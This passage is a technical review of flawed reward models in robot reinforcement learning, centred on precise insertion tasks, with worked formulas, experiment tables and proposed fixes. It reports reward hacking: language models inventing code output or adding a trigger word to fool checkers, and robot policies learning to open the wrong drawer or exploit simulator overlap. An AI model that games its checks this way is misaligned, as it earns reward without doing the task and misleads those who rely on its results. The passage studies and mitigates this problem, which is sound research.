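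The models improved at first, then levelled off below models trained with a correct checker. By about step 50, they had learned to get close enough that the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. With almost every answer earning the full reward, training no longer favoured exact answers over approximate ones. A robot policy trained this way would learn to bring the module near its seat reliably, but would not improve further.

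Another checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct reasoning, and their scores levelled off. When it was "python", they learned to write code and invent its output, and their scores collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language models, reports that 85.6% of answers were correct with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". It also reports that the models didn't exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time.

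These outcomes depended on whether the models could easily learn the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour interfered with solving the problem. The initial rate of false positives didn't predict them, and a very low rate could still lead to a collapse. When a checker instead rejected correct answers in one common format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up nearly as good as models trained with a correct checker.

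### When false negatives are just as harmful

False positives aren't always much worse than false negatives. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a checker that missed 70% of correct programs led to a score of 16.0%, and one that accepted 70% of incorrect programs led to a score of 14.6%. The comparison is fair because both checkers have an index of 0.3.

Their analysis also implies that the order can reverse. In their training method, the speed of learning at a given success rate is proportional to

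$$\frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where TPR is the share of successes that earn a reward, FPR is the share of failures that do, and $q$ is the share of all attempts that earn one. At a success rate of 5%, the checker that misses successes leaves $q$ at 0.015, while the one that accepts failures raises it to 0.715. By this formula, learning is 3.7 times as fast with the false negatives. At a success rate of 95% the values swap, and learning is 3.7 times as fast with the false positives. False positives are therefore the more harmful random error while most attempts fail, which is the usual situation early in training.

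False negatives can also delay the start of learning. The untrained arm takes about 28 hours to seat the module by accident, so a classifier that misses half of the successes doubles the average wait for the first reward to about 56 hours.

A systematic false negative can block learning if it covers every success the policy can currently reach. For example, if the gripper always hides the connector when the module is seated correctly, and the classifier outputs "failure" whenever the connector is hidden, then seating it correctly never earns a reward. Sometimes the policy learns to avoid such an error. The survey describes a language model that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English. An arm might similarly learn to let go of the module and move aside, which would be harmless, or to seat it at an angle that leaves the connector visible.

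Some false positives have little effect because the policy doesn't learn to produce more of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests missed some mistakes. In three families of language models, training did not increase the share of wrong programs that passed. The paper's explanation is that the tests still separated right from wrong programs on average, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

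### Success and failure can rise together

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the HIL-SERL team) shows that a rising success rate can hide a growing failure. The researchers trained policies with learned rewards and used the simulator's exact state to record what the robot actually did.

In the first task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of its attempts and made a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts, and the team tested each resulting policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

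| Reward used for training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with each learned reward increased wrong-object failures at least as much as successes. With the true reward, success rose more and wrong-object failures barely changed, so neither the task nor the training algorithm explains the increase in these failures. Liang and colleagues had reported that RoboReward gave top scores for handling the wrong object, and these experiments show that their own model, Robometer, has the same weakness. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the success test from Robometer's recipe accepted 89% of wrong-object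 failures but only 73% of successes.

To find out why, the team kept the same videos but changed the instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell to almost zero. When it was to open the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening scored 0.75, while videos of the top drawer opening scored 0.60. Robometer can evidently detect that the robot is opening a drawer, but not whether it is the requested one.

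The team then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, without further training. They tested three policies for each reward, with 40 trials per policy.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with Robometer nearly tripled the wrong-object failures on the real arm. The 14-point gap between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain but unlikely to be due to chance alone. The experiment shows that bad behavior learned in simulation carries over to a real robot, but it doesn't test whether training on the real robot would produce that behavior.

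### Why a good accuracy score missed the problem

Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time on the starting policy's attempts. For wrong-object failures, this fell to 53.9%, barely better than guessing.

The overall figure hides the problem because wrong-object failures made up only 72 of the 424 failures. In most of the others, the robot made little progress, and Robometer ranked successes above them 91.4% of the time. Weighting the two figures by the number of failures gives the overall one:

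$$\tfrac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \tfrac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

A precise insertion task could produce the same pattern. If most failures end with the module far from the slot, a reward model can have a high overall score without recognising any near misses.

### Which behaviours become more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of training that balances reward against staying close to the starting policy. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces attempt $\tau$, and let $r(\tau)$ be the attempt's reward. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi(\tau)$ that maximise

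$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting behaviour, and a larger $\beta$ penalises that movement more. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't raise the total, so $r(\tau) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$ must be the same for every attempt. Solving for $\pi$ gives

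$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

This formula is called an exponential tilt. It multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a type of outcome $c$, such as a wrong-object failure, the share of attempts changes from $p_0(c)$ to

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} \;\approx\; p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right)$$

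The approximation holds for large $\beta$, when $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Under such mild training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of all attempts, even if success scores higher.

In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes are well above the overall average, by 0.32 and 0.29, so the formula predicts that both will increase. The remaining failures must average about 0.18. As a rough calculation, suppose every attempt scores exactly the average for its type and $\beta$ is 0.5:

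| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Factor $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3% |

Successes gain 12.5 points and wrong-object failures gain 8.9, while the other failures become less frequent. The team calculated gains of 9.7 and 7.2 points using the score of every attempt. The measured gains, averaged over eight training runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The team chose $\beta$ to match the rise in average reward by the end of training, so only the direction of the changes is a true prediction. The formula also can't account for behaviour that the starting policy never showed, which training can create.

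With stronger training, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a simpler setup than the main experiment, training only chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the policy's movements. In one run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Someone tracking only the success rate would have noticed this problem, but not the one in the main experiment.

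### A check before training

The formula's prediction depends only on the starting policy's attempts, so a team can test a reward before using it:

1. Run the starting policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, the failure of interest or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the failure of interest with that of the attempts it could replace.

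If the failure scores higher, the check predicts that training will make it more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. In the starting policy's real drawer attempts, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have given a warning there too.

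The last step requires some judgement. In the team's second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target. The right comparison was therefore with successful stacks rather than all attempts.

When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target and stood in the position that Robometer scored higher, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55. The check predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks, and their rate rose from 20% to 69%. When the team swapped the two cubes, stacking the target scored 0.73 and stacking the decoy scored 0.52. The check predicted no increase, and training eliminated the wrong-object stacks. The check also correctly predicted no increase in a third arrangement,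 where the decoy was sometimes blue and easier to tell apart.

The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies of the main training method, and the team made seven of them before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and their rewards are closely related. The check also requires someone to know which failure to look for, and the starting policy must produce that failure often enough to estimate the failure's average score.

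These experiments did not test near misses, but the formula applies to any failure with a high score. If a module 1 mm short of its seat scores 0.61 and the average attempt scores 0.32, the formula predicts that mild training will make such near misses more common, even if seated modules score 0.64.

### Scoring the video again with other objects put back

The team's fix removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program restores the state recorded at each of the eight video frames that Robometer receives. In each state, it moves every object not named in the instruction back to its original position and renders the frame again. It then gives the new frames to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, for example, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start.

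This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures in the starting policy's drawer attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, which was below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training with the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. On the real arm, the resulting policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and had wrong-object failures in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the large increase, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

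Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back didn't help, which confirms that moving them back is what matters. A simpler rule, giving no reward if any other object moved by more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. The robot had slightly moved another drawer in 85 of its 88 original successes, so the rule would have marked nearly all of them as failures. Training with these false negatives reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

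The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. It also can't correct a near miss in an insertion task. If the memory module is 1 mm short of its seat, the program leaves it there because the module is the object named in the instruction, and the new frames look just like the old ones.

### Does accuracy on test data predict the policy?

The evidence seems to conflict on whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between reward model accuracy and policy performance, but in *CRITICHACK*, a policy learned a bad habit from a reward model with a good overall score. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2025 ICML paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, which found that low training error doesn't guarantee low regret. **Regret** is the difference between the true return of the best possible policy and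 that of the trained policy.

A simple example shows how a low error can go with a high regret. Suppose a reward model is wrong about one attempt in 1,000, always when the module sits wedged at a particular angle, and gives those attempts the full reward. Its error on the test data is 0.1%. If training produces a policy that wedges the module this way every time, the error on that policy's attempts is 100% and the policy never succeeds. In general, if $D$ is the test data and no kind of attempt is more than $C$ times as common under the trained policy as in $D$, then

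$$\text{error under the trained policy} \;\le\; C \times \text{error on } D$$

With $C = 1{,}000$ and an error of 0.1%, the limit is 100%, so the low test error guarantees nothing.

These results address different questions. The correlation comes from versions of a single model. Their weaknesses were probably similar, so improving the average may have reduced most of them together. Fluri and colleagues studied what a low error can guarantee, not what usually happens. *CRITICHACK* gives a practical example of an average hiding one important type of failure.

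Comparing average scores also predicted the change in that failure better than a common measure of accuracy did. Across the five drawer runs that chose among fixed noise patterns, the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the overall average had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in those failures. The accuracy measure, how well Robometer ranked successes above wrong-object failures, had a correlation of only 0.10. The exact values mean little with so few runs. The stronger evidence is that the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes over 26 settings, which also included stacking and another reward model.

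Studies of language models also suggest that accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a checker that was far more accurate on test data improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Test accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models, but it isn't enough to justify trusting one on a precise task.

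A reward model's test score can also become outdated as the policy improves. The survey describes a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak language model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. That study didn't involve reinforcement learning, but a robot's reward model may similarly reject a smaller share of failures as near misses become more common.

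## How can false rewards be prevented or contained?

HIL-SERL trained reliable policies with success classifiers whose error rates seem too high for that purpose. Luo and colleagues measured classifier accuracies of 97% for the memory module, 95% for a solid-state drive (SSD) and 96% for a USB plug. If the memory-module classifier wrongly rewarded 3% of frames in which the module was not seated, independently each time, about 95% of failed ten-second attempts would earn at least one false reward. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training on a real arm, the policies still succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. The team also ran its motherboard policies in sequence, and the computer booted afterwards.

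### Why 97% accuracy was enough

In HIL-SERL, the operator first chooses and crops camera views that show the outcome. The operator then collects 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure to train the reward classifier, pressing a button whenever the part is in place. If the trained classifier makes mistakes, the operator records more examples of the situations it gets wrong. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and, during training, takes over the arm whenever the policy gets stuck or is heading toward failure.

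Luo and colleagues don't report how many false rewards the classifier gave during training, so any explanation of the result is an inference. Part of the explanation may be that most of the errors were harmless. On 1,200 images with the same mix as the training data, 97% accuracy means 36 mistakes. If all 36 were missed successes, the classifier would miss 18% of seated frames and never reward an unseated one. A missed frame does little harm here, because the module stays in the slot and the classifier gets another image a tenth of a second later.

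The classifier also had to work only in a narrow range of situations. The arm already held the module, and its starting position varied by 4 cm in each horizontal direction and 6° of rotation. Training took 32,000 steps, or at least 320 attempts. A policy is less likely to find a rare classifier error in that many steps than in the millions common in simulation.

People probably also helped prevent or contain false rewards. Half of every training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, so the algorithm keeps training on examples of correct insertions. An operator watching the robot can also notice when attempts end too early and add those images to the classifier's failure examples.

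The experiments show that corrections help, but not whether they do so by containing false rewards. Without corrections, success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory module and to 0% on a car dashboard. Corrections also help a policy find its first successes, which could explain the whole difference. On a third task, flipping an object in a pan, policies reached 100% without any corrections, using a classifier that was also 97% accurate, though a flipped object is much easier to see than a fully seated connector.

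Corrections can also cause errors. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, especially early in training. The algorithm then overestimates the value of states, probably because the operator's successes make the states the policy reached by itself look more likely to lead to success than they are.

A rerun by another team suggests that the low-level controller, which turns the policy's commands into joint torques, limited performance more than the classifier did. *PAKT* reports an average success rate of 88% for HIL-SERL on the memory module over five training runs. Replacing only the controller raised this to 99%. Both versions used the same kind of image classifier, so the reward can't explain most of the original failures.

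Most of the human labour goes into supervising training. In the rerun, 20 demonstrations for the memory module took about four minutes, while Luo and colleagues trained each policy for this task for an hour and a half with an operator present. Their four motherboard tasks took more than six hours of training in total. The operator intervenes less often as the policy improves, and eventually not at all, but each new task needs its own classifier, demonstrations and a policy trained from scratch. For some tasks, a person also has to reset the scene after every attempt.

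### Collecting near misses before training

*PAKT* uses more data for its classifiers, about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure per task. The operator deliberately includes near misses, such as a module that is only partly inserted, sits lower on one side than the other, or touches the wrong slot. With these examples, a classifier can't separate the two classes just by checking whether the module is near the slot.

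*PAKT* attributes fewer false positives and a much more reliable reward to training the classifier on near-miss images. This is very plausible because such images are rare in most datasets, but the paper does not compare the classifier with one trained without them.

*PAKT* also pays the reward only when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. This threshold is less strict than it looks, because the output depends on the proportion of successes in the training data. For a well-calibrated classifier,

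$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{failure})} \times \frac{\text{number of successes}}{\text{number of failures}}$$

The ratio of positive to negative training images is 1/2 in *PAKT* and 1/5 in HIL-SERL. If the images within each class were the same, an output of 0.85 from the *PAKT* classifier would correspond to 0.69 from a classifier trained on the HIL-SERL proportions. A team that uses the same threshold with different training data therefore gets a different balance of false positives and false negatives.

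Labels near the boundary between failure and success are still prone to error. The software labels every frame a success while the operator holds down a button. At ten frames a second, pressing the button 0.3 seconds too early mislabels three frames in which the part is not yet seated, and these are the failure frames that look most like success.

The classifier can also still reward near misses that nobody anticipated. The operator collects the data before training, and the classifier then stays fixed, so a policy that finds a new source of false rewards can keep exploiting it. VICE and active queries to a person address this by adding states the policy visits to the classifier's data during training. More data doesn't help if success and failure look the same in the camera images.

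### Demanding more confidence

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, trained a policy partly on imagined attempts. A world model, which is a network that predicts what the cameras would show if the robot took certain actions, generated 500 videos for each kind of task. A vision-language model judged which of them showed success, and the policy learned to imitate those. People labelled 40 attempts to test the judge. When the team asked it for a plain yes or no, it gave these answers:

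| | Judged a success | Judged a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 15 | 7 |
| Actual failure | 8 | 10 |

The judge accepted 44% of the failures, so about a third of its success verdicts were false. Guo and colleagues then accepted an attempt only if the model gave the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced false positives on the same 40 attempts.

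A stricter threshold also rejects more successes. On a real arm, each rejected success wastes robot time, but a world model can generate more videos to replace the lost ones. Suppose 46% of the 500 imagined attempts succeed, which was the policy's average success rate on the real robot before this training. At the error rates in the table, the policy would imitate 157 successes and 120 failures. If a stricter threshold kept 40% of successes and 10% of failures, the policy would imitate 92 successes and 27 failures, and the share of correct examples would rise from 57% to 77%.

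An imagined attempt can also earn a false reward when the judge assesses the video correctly, because the world model may show the robot succeeding where it would really have failed. Guo and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded actions in the world model. After training on expert demonstrations, the world model showed success in 11 of 20 cases where the real robot had failed. Adding the policy's own real attempts, including failures, to the training data reduced this to 1 of 20.

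After two rounds of training, the average success rate on five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and scooping snacks, rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Imitating only real successes gave 75.2%. The team didn't train a policy without the threshold, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the threshold.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) similarly turns Robometer's success estimate into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.85. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a policy that takes images and a written instruction.) *TOPReward* (2026) uses a model's probability of answering "True" directly as the reward, which keeps more information but also rewards near misses. If a seated module scores 0.90 and a near miss 0.75, then with a discount factor of 0.97 the near miss is worth more whenever the policy reaches it at least six steps sooner. With a threshold of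 0.8, the near miss would get zero reward.

Thresholds only remove false successes that the model is less certain about than real ones. A near miss that looks exactly like success gets the same probability, so it passes any threshold that a real success passes. The right threshold also depends on the prompt. *TOPReward* found that wrapping the question in a model's usual chat format can make the probabilities much less useful, so a threshold chosen for one format may not suit another.

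### Demanding a clear improvement

Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, also train a policy on imagined attempts, but they apply their threshold to the improvement over the policy's expected behaviour. Their rewards come from a small network trained to reproduce Robometer's progress estimates. When the task was to put a marker into a cup, Robometer sometimes failed to distinguish small differences in placement, so the team looked for a way to keep these errors out of the policy's training data.

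From one starting state $z_t$, the system imagines several sequences of $H$ steps and calculates an advantage for each:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{k-1} R(z_{t+k}) + \gamma^H V(z_{t+H}) - V(z_t)$$

Here $R$ is the predicted reward and $V$ is the policy's expected return from a state. The policy learns from the sequence with the highest advantage, and only if that advantage is above 0.1.

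The subtraction removes errors that affect a whole scene equally. If unusual lighting raises every reward by $c$, and $V$ is too high by the matching amount of $c/(1-\gamma)$, the extra terms cancel. An error that appears only when the marker lands beside the cup doesn't cancel, because it raises rewards only at the end of the sequence.

Choosing the best of several sequences also favours overestimates. Suppose four sequences are no better than the policy's usual behaviour, and their estimated advantages have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will exceed 0.1 about half the time. A higher threshold would prevent more of these mistakes but would also discard small, genuine improvements, which are common in precise tasks. Jain and colleagues report that training on imagined data improved real success rates by 38%, but they don't compare different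 thresholds.

A system can also withhold a reward when the model's output doesn't make sense. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), a vision-language model selects reward terms and the objects they apply to, and a program computes the reward in a simulator. If the selection names an object the simulator can't identify, or leaves out one that a term requires, the program gives no reward rather than using a substitute. Like Robo-Dopamine's consistency check, this catches contradictions but not plausible mistakes. A selection that names the wrong connector passes if that connector exists.

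### Describing before judging

Some false rewards arise because the instruction tells the model what to expect. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to reward each moment of a video for "unfolding the shirt", although the video showed a robot folding it. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames, so any movement earned a reward.

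Their method, D&A (short for "describe and assess"), withholds the instruction from the part of the system that describes the video:

1. A vision-language model sees the video and the instruction and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. In a separate call, a model receives the video and the list, but not the instruction, and describes what the robot does.
3. In another separate call, a model receives the description and the instruction. It writes down what success would look like, then scores each moment from 0 to 1 against that criterion.

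Without the list of objects, the description might just mention "a book" when the instruction depends on which book. The list includes irrelevant objects so that it doesn't reveal the task.

D&A needs no training on robot data. With Gemini 3 Flash it roughly matched Robometer and RoboReward on three benchmarks, and with GPT-6 Astra it scored best on all three. Memmel and colleagues trained policies for three real tasks and report success rates 95%, 15% and 45% higher than with other reward models. In the task with the largest gain, *TOPReward* gave high rewards for picking up either an ice cream cone or a banana, although the instruction asked for only one. A description that names the object makes this mistake easy to catch, and unlike the re-rendered rewards in *CRITICHACK*, it doesn't require a simulator.

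Lee and colleagues used a similar idea to diagnose mistakes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had given the full score of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, and only 2 to one in which the robot opened a drawer. The team asked the model to describe such videos in detail, to check whether it had hallucinated events.

D&A probably solves the smaller part of the problem for precise insertion. It reduces the tendency to assume success, but errors remain when the video lacks the evidence or the model overlooks it. The final score depends on a text description, which can't include a 1 mm gap that the describing model didn't see. The method also samples only a few frames to save computation. With eight frames over a ten-second attempt, for example, the frames are about 1.4 seconds apart, so half a second of pressing can fall entirely between two of them.

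### Sensing contact

A force reading can separate two states that look identical. Take the camera image that shows a seated module 70% of the time and an unseated one 30% of the time. Suppose a certain force pattern occurs in 90% of successful insertions and 5% of failed ones, independently of the image. When the pattern occurs, the odds of success become

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 42$$

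which is a probability of about 98%. When it doesn't occur, the probability falls to about 20%. Rewarding only attempts with the pattern cuts the share of false rewards from 30% to about 2%, at the cost of missing a tenth of the successes.

These percentages are invented, and the main robot experiments don't show how large the gain would be in practice. HIL-SERL gives force and torque readings to the policy, but its success classifier receives only images. *PAKT* uses no force readings in its policy or its reward. VLAW and WEAVER judge success from video. Jain and colleagues say cameras can miss contact, grip stability and applied force, among other things, and suggest touch or force sensors as a next step. Since about 2020, roboticists have combined images and touch in models that estimate progress on insertion tasks, and force readings have revealed failed peg insertions on a real arm.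 To measure the gain directly, researchers could train the same policy with and without force readings in the reward, on a task where near misses are common.

Force data can also mislead a success classifier. In *PAKT*, the operator can guide the arm by pushing it, and the robot estimates outside forces from its joint torques. That estimate can't separate the operator's push from contact with the slot, so a classifier trained on such recordings might learn to recognise the push.

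High force by itself doesn't prove success either, because a module jammed against the rim resists as strongly as one that has reached the bottom. The click of a latch would be better evidence, and a microphone could pick it up, but in HIL-SERL the insertion stops before the latch closes. Combining force with measured depth would rule out a jam at the rim, but not a module that has slipped in the gripper and is pressing against an obstacle with the tool at the expected height.

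### Correcting rewards during learning

Some algorithms try to estimate the true rewards from the erroneous ones. Wang and colleagues rescale the observed rewards, assuming that error rates are the same in every state. The distributional reward critic, a more flexible method, trains a network to predict how often each reward value occurs for a given state and action, then replaces the observed reward with the most frequent value.

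Suppose a classifier rewards a tilted module in 30% of frames. The most frequent value is 0, so the method removes the false rewards without knowing the error rate. But if the classifier does so in 60% of frames, the most frequent value is 1, and the correction raises the average reward for this failure from 0.6 to 1. The method therefore assumes that the correct value is the most common one in each state.

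That assumption fits random sensor errors much better than near misses. The robot also never returns to exactly the same state, so the network has to combine rewards from similar states. If it treats a module 1 mm short of its seat as similar to a seated one, the many correct rewards for seated modules can lead it to rate the near miss as a success.

*PAKT* trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, which is another common safeguard. This limits overestimation when the networks make different errors. It doesn't help against a false reward, because both networks learn from it.

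### Errors in shaping and errors in the success reward

Potential-based shaping offers the strongest guarantee against errors in a learned reward, but only for the dense part. If the training program sets the final potential to zero, all the progress estimates cancel except the first, which is subtracted from the return of every attempt. Errors of any size, systematic or random, therefore can't change which policy has the highest expected return, as long as the program uses the same estimate both times a step appears in the sum.

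A learned success reward has no such protection. If the model gives a false reward $b(s_T)$ when an attempt ends after $T$ steps in state $s_T$, the return changes by $\gamma^T b(s_T)$. That amount depends on where the attempt ends, which the policy controls.

Suppose one policy jams the module after 30 steps and another seats it after 50. The discount factor is 0.97, the first progress estimate is 0.2, and the reward for success is 1.

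| Errors in the learned reward | Return for jamming | Return for seating |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Jammed module gets a progress of 0.95 instead of 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Jammed module gets the success reward | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The large progress error changes neither total, while the false success reward makes jamming the better choice.

Misleading progress estimates can still slow training down, as Robometer's probably did on one set of simulated tasks.

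Calling a progress score a potential isn't enough to get the guarantee. In their experiments with recorded data, Memmel and colleagues treat D&A's scores $p_t$ as a potential, but they rate each action sequence of $C$ steps by the plain difference

$$A_t = p_{t+C} - p_t$$

This rating doesn't include later steps, so they can't correct an error at its end. If the model overrates a jammed module by 0.2, the actions that caused the jam are also rated 0.2 too high, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat them.

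A learned progress model is therefore safest when something more reliable decides success. A circuit can do this for a USB plug, and a person can do it for many other tasks with tolerable effort. When Luo and colleagues trained an arm to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, a person judged every attempt. Training took 500 attempts over 75 minutes, or one judgement every nine seconds, and the final policy succeeded every time.

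A classifier could reduce that work if the person checked only the attempts it labels as successes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the classifier correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures. The person would then review about 26 of every 100 attempts and could reject any false positives they can see. Successes that the classifier missed would still be labeled as failures, and near misses that the person can't distinguish from successes would still be rewarded.

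## When is a reward written as code still the better choice?

A reward written as code is often the better choice for rigid parts with accurate digital models. In a simulator, the code can use a memory module's exact position and contacts, and only the trained policy has to work with real sensors. A coded reward is also a good choice on a real arm when a circuit or switch can detect the outcome directly.

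### Comparing whole shapes

Even with exact positions, a reward written as code can measure alignment badly. A common method marks a few points on the peg, called keypoints, and measures how far they are from their target positions. If all the keypoints lie on the peg's axis, turning the peg around that axis doesn't move them, so the reward doesn't reflect a rotation error that prevents a rectangular peg from being inserted. If some keypoints lie off the axis, the reward penalises a round peg for turning, although it fits at any angle.

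Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, compared the peg's whole surface with its target position instead. Their reward uses a signed distance field, which gives the distance $\phi(x)$ from any point $x$ to the nearest point on a surface. The sign shows whether the point is inside or outside. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before training, the program picks 1,000 points on the surface of the peg's digital model.
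2. It places a copy of the model in the fully inserted position, divides the space around it into small cells, and stores the signed distance to the copy's surface for each cell.
3. At every training step, it moves the 1,000 points to the peg's current position and looks up their distances.
4. It combines the distances into an average $\bar d$ and takes the negative logarithm as the reward.

$$r = -\log \bar d, \qquad \bar d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x_i)^2}$$

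(The paper's text describes this root-mean-square average, but its results table gives a plain average.)

A round peg that turns in its hole still fills the same space, so its distance stays at zero. If a square peg 16 mm wide turns by 5°, its corners stick out of the target surface by 0.67 mm and the reward drops. The logarithm keeps the reward sensitive close to the goal, because halving $\bar d$ adds 0.69 to the reward whether $\bar d$ falls from 8 mm to 4 mm or from 0.08 mm to 0.04 mm.

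The team trained simulated policies with four rewards, on pegs with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm:

| Reward | Full insertions | At least partial insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoints on the axis | 15.4% | 64.4% |
| Keypoints on three axes | 54.2% | 83.8% |
| Distance between the point clouds of peg and hole | 1.8% | 47.8% |
| Signed distance | 88.6% | 96.6% |

All four rewards had access to the same exact positions, so the choice of formula alone explains why one almost never succeeded and another succeeded almost 90% of the time. The success test was fairly generous, because it accepted a peg within 3 mm of full depth. With the same margin, it would accept a memory module that was 2 mm short of its seat.

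### When the simulation is wrong

Simulated solids can overlap slightly when they collide. A policy can exploit this by pushing the peg partly through the wall of the hole, and the reward formula then rewards a position that a real peg couldn't reach. Tang and colleagues therefore measured the deepest overlap in each attempt, discarded attempts with more than 1 mm, and scaled down the return of the others according to the depth of the overlap. The success rate was between 85% and 88% with both discarding and scaling, depending on how much overlap was allowed in a successful attempt, and below 40% with only one or neither.

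The team then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, giving them target positions that were off by up to 2 mm in each horizontal direction. The arm fully inserted 100 of 120 parts and partly inserted another 10. The parts included power plugs that the policies had never trained on. Most failures happened because the part slipped in the gripper or wedged in the hole, and the robot had no force or touch sensor to detect either. NVIDIA has since used concepts from this work in a training workflow for gear assembly.

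Some tasks are still hard to simulate. Tang and colleagues give the example of fitting elastic cables onto pulleys, where a simulator may be too inaccurate or too slow. For such tasks, training on the real robot with a learned reward, as HIL-SERL does, may be more practical.

### Insertion with 0.02 mm of clearance

In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) used a reward written as code for much tighter holes. When they first tried a keypoint reward, some policies that couldn't get the peg into the hole lowered it beside the block containing the hole, which reduced the distance to the target without inserting the peg.

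Their own reward scores horizontal alignment, rotation and depth separately. Each error $d$ passes through a function that is highest at zero:

$$r_i(d) = \frac{1}{e^{k_i d} + b_i + e^{-k_i d}}$$

With $d_{xy}$ for the horizontal error in metres, $d_R$ for the rotation error and $d_z$ for the remaining depth, the main part of the reward for a hexagonal peg is

$$2.5\,r_{xy}(d_{xy}) + 2.5\,r_R(d_R) + 2.5\,e^{-100\,d_{xy}}\;\mathbb{1}[d_R < 1^\circ]\;r_z(d_z)$$

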